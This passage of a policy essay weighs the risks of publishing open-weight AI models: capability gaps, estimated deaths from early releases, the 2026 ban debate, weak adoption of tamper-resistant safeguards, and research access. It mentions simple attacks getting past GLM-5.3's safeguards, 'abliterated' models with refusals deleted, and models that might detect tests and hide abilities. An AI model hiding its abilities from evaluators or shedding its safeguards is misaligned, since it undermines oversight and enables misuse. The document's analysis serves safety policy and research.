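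Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI estimated the average gap since January 2026 at four months, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model in October, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

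The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, which would make the shorter estimates too low. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

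### What one company's restraint achieves

These gaps allow a rough estimate of the harm a single release adds. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, anyone could download abilities that another open-weight developer would probably have offered about three months later. If open models at that level cause 100,000 deaths a year, as in Greenblatt's estimate, having them three months early would cause about 25,000 additional deaths. If open models are as far behind in biology as in hacking, it would cause 50,000 to 58,000. Anthropic would prevent those deaths by keeping its weights closed, but not the deaths that other developers' models cause afterwards.

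Publishing a model's weights adds less risk when the model is no better than the best open one. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and had a higher general score. Ergo therefore didn't raise the general ability of open models, although a general score can hide differences in biology or hacking.

This way of counting assumes that a release does not speed up other developers. A release probably does, since they can study the published weights and train their own models on the released model's answers. If so, the harm from publishing a leading model is greater than estimated, because the next open model also arrives sooner.

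### Whether governments could keep weights closed everywhere

The objection would be much stronger if a government, or several together, could stop every developer from publishing dangerous models. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the debate to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

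The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. An early copy lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

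Anthropic did not ask for a ban either. In a separate statement, Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests would have to be global to work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Mozilla had signed the letter and was therefore a party to the dispute, but its account fits the rest of the record.

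A company deciding in late 2026 can realistically assume that other developers will keep publishing weights. A government weighing a rule for all developers still has reason to consider a world without new open models, though the models already released would remain.

New research on built-in safeguards cannot make the copies of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded safer, so its value for open models depends on future releases. If all developers stopped publishing weights, the research would lose that value, even though many dangerous open models would remain in use.

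### Why partial adoption protects so little

Safety research on open-weight models would still have value if a developer released no weights of its own, partly because it could protect people from other developers' models. But it can do so only if those developers build the safeguards into their models, and an attacker can choose a model without them.

If nine of ten equally capable open models had a safeguard that nobody could remove, someone who picked a model at random would get the unprotected one a tenth of the time, but someone who looked for it would always find it. The nine developers' safeguards would therefore hardly hinder careful attackers.

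Such a safeguard would help more if the leading open-weight developer adopted it. Suppose Moonshot had built one into Kimi K3.1 Pro, leaving Ergo as the best unprotected model. On Raschka's figures, attackers would have had to use a model whose abilities were about 84 days behind Kimi's. At 100,000 deaths a year, that delay would save about 23,000 lives, or half as many if the safeguard only halved the harm. If Amazon had protected Ergo but Moonshot had left Kimi unprotected, attackers would have used Kimi, the better model.

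Safety research has some value even if only some developers adopt it, because careless attackers may use whatever model they already have. But defending the research on the grounds that other developers release their weights is only as convincing as the evidence that the developers of the strongest open models will use it.

### What open-weight developers have adopted

That evidence is thin. In Casper and colleagues' survey of ten open-weight developers, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported fine-tuning attacks on its own model. The documentation for six models included something about selecting training data for safety. Three had a paragraph and two had one to three sentences, and some of the accounts were about fine-tuning rather than the initial training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. None mentioned releasing the model in stages.

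Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why developers do not mention these methods: they are not using them, they are using them without saying so, or effective methods do not yet exist. The results for TAR make the third reason plausible. If effective methods do not yet exist, more research could increase adoption, and the current lack of adoption is weak evidence of what developers would do with a safeguard that worked.

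OpenAI's caution with gpt-oss did not set a standard for other developers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues mention hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone. People often call these versions "abliterated", after the technique of deleting a model's tendency to refuse. The numbers show strong demand for models that don't refuse, but they don't measure how much harm results, since many users are only tired of refusals to harmless questions. More disturbingly, Casper and colleagues report that altered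 open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They examined the documentation of five widely misused image and video generators and found that only two came with any mention of selecting training data for safety.

The survey covers models released up to October 2025, and Z.AI, an important developer, has released others since. The documentation for its GLM-4.5, from July 2025, mentioned none of the safeguards in the survey. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, from June 2026. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology that could be misused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

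In August 2026, Z.AI temporarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly doing this. Concordia had worked with Z.AI and was not a neutral judge, but the delay was a real change of practice. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training stays with the model when someone downloads it.

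*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and Claude's safeguards may have included external filters. Still, the result suggests that Z.AI needs to fix these simpler weaknesses before resistance to fine-tuning would matter, because an attacker who can get an answer more easily has no reason to fine-tune.

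According to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.3's licence also has a safety condition that requires a security review for users above a $10 billion threshold. This condition may influence large companies, but criminals can ignore it.

Developers have few commercial reasons to do more. A built-in safeguard protects people who aren't the developer's customers by making the model harder to misuse, but it may also make the model less useful to customers, who can switch to a rival. Casper and colleagues also describe private companies' incentives as limited. Developers have been more willing to publish separate filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which help honest businesses that run open models but do not stop attackers.

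Small models may be an exception. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* pointed out that people often use small models for narrow purposes such as mathematics or programming. A developer could leave virology, or even all of biology, out of a small model's training data without losing many customers. If so, data filtering will probably spread first among small models, which are the least dangerous.

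### Whether the research needs another frontier release

Because other developers publish their weights, safeguards research can be worth funding even when it gives a company no reason to publish its own next model. Much of this research requires weights, but not necessarily those of new models or the most capable ones. The table shows the largest models used in some of the main studies on the disputed subjects.

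| Subject | Study | Largest model | Where the weights came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | Tamirisa and colleagues (main tests) | 8 billion weights | Already public, from Meta |
| Data filtering | *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Trained for the study |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Lee and colleagues | 2 billion | Already public, from Google |
| Removable modules | Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Trained for the study |
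| Tampering as a test | Che and colleagues | 8 billion | Already public, from Meta |
| The safety gap | Dombrowski and colleagues | 405 billion | Already public, from Meta |
| Cheap removal of refusals | Yong and colleagues | About 1 trillion | Already public, from Moonshot |

Five of the seven studies used only models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion, over a hundred times as many. None of the seven required a developer to publish a new leading model.

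The pattern is similar in AI research generally. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, read 516 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. Of these, 242 used the models in ways that required the weights. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights, small enough to run on one processor or a small group of them. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, appeared in about a fifth of the cases. The sample is biased towards small models because Miller and colleagues chose families partly by how often people downloaded them. The newest family dated from April 2024, so the sample cannot show how researchers responded to DeepSeek's R1.

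The commenter who found little safety research on DeepSeek's largest models wrote in 2025. Another participant expected large open models to become more useful to safety researchers as the software for working with them improved. There are signs of this. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, and several groups tested Z.AI's models for dangerous abilities in 2026. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from October in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

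In most of this newer work, researchers give a model tasks and observe what it does, which they could do through an ordinary API, as they do with closed models. There is much less evidence of growth in work that requires the weights of very large models, such as fine-tuning them or reading their activations. In a lecture in October 2026, Lambert listed open-weight models that have been important for research. The most recent was Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and none came from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI, although all three appear in the lecture's timeline of major releases. The list is one lecturer's selection rather than a count of papers, but it is consistent with the commenter's impression.

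Large models do matter for some questions about safeguards, such as whether data filtering still works in them and how much effort it takes to undo. Researchers with enough computing power can study how much effort attacks require on the trillion-weight models already public. Another release would help mainly if the new model behaved in ways that no existing open model does, such as being better at detecting tests and hiding its abilities. Researchers studying loss of control therefore have a reason to want access to such a model, but those studying tamper resistance have only a weak one.

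### What controlled access could replace

A developer can give researchers some of what they need without publishing the weights. Miller and colleagues divided the uses of models in their sample into eight kinds. Five of them, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, were possible only with the weights. One, prompting, did not need them. The remaining two, fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings, mostly needed them, because closed developers' APIs offered very limited versions of both. Safety research depends most on those two, and a developer could in principle offer much fuller versions of them. Miller and colleagues think companies hold back to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue.

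Vetted downloads would give researchers everything, at the risk of a leak like that of the first Llama model. Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to let people use a model without handing over a complete working copy, which they see as possible steps before a full release:

- *Splitting the model.* Users run some of its layers on their own computers and the developer runs the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and nobody knows how much harder a large one would be.
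- *Locking it to hardware.* The model runs only on certified secure machines, which many university groups could not afford.
- *Encrypting it.* Users get a model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle tens of millions of weights, tens of thousands of times too few for a leading model.

None of these is ready to replace open weights for research on the largest models. A fuller research API or a secure room for vetted visitors would be simpler, but the developer would decide who may study its model, which is a problem when the findings might embarrass it. Developers also retire closed models, and Miller and colleagues note that nobody can then repeat the experiments. Chinese organisations contributed to 38 per cent of the papers in their sample, and an American company might well refuse those organisations access to its best model.

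Publishing weights doesn't guarantee that researchers can study a model freely, either. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers have licence terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing, and do not consistently promise researchers protection from legal action.

### Open release, neutrality and tiers

The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made the case from experience, since his company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replied that attackers adapt faster. According to The Next Web, he said that a ransomware gang, for example,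 can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

Helping defenders is a weak reason for a company to publish another model as capable as existing open ones, because defenders can already download the models that attackers use. It is a stronger reason to publish a model that is better than any existing open one, but attackers would get that model too.

Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and says that most AI safety organisations have quietly been neutral too. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he predicts that a campaign for a ban would fail and use up political goodwill that safety advocates need for other causes. He is also reassured by closed models' lead over open ones, which he estimates at about six months. If companies align their closed models, those models could use that time to warn people about dangerous open ones and prepare defences. The lead is about six months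 in hacking but only three or four months in general ability, so there may be less time to prepare than he assumes.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations want common release standards to replace each developer's private judgement. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and only verified users could get the weights of some future models, for approved purposes. They also call for more investment in tamper resistance and unlearning, and better preparation in fields such as DNA synthesis. They treat safeguards only as a way to make a release less dangerous, so the objection gives no reason to reject their proposal.

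The tiered system would be hard to apply to every open model. Özcan and colleagues describe existing rules as scattered, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk did not cover open models. If the system bound only American developers, it would have applied to Ergo but not to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger model.
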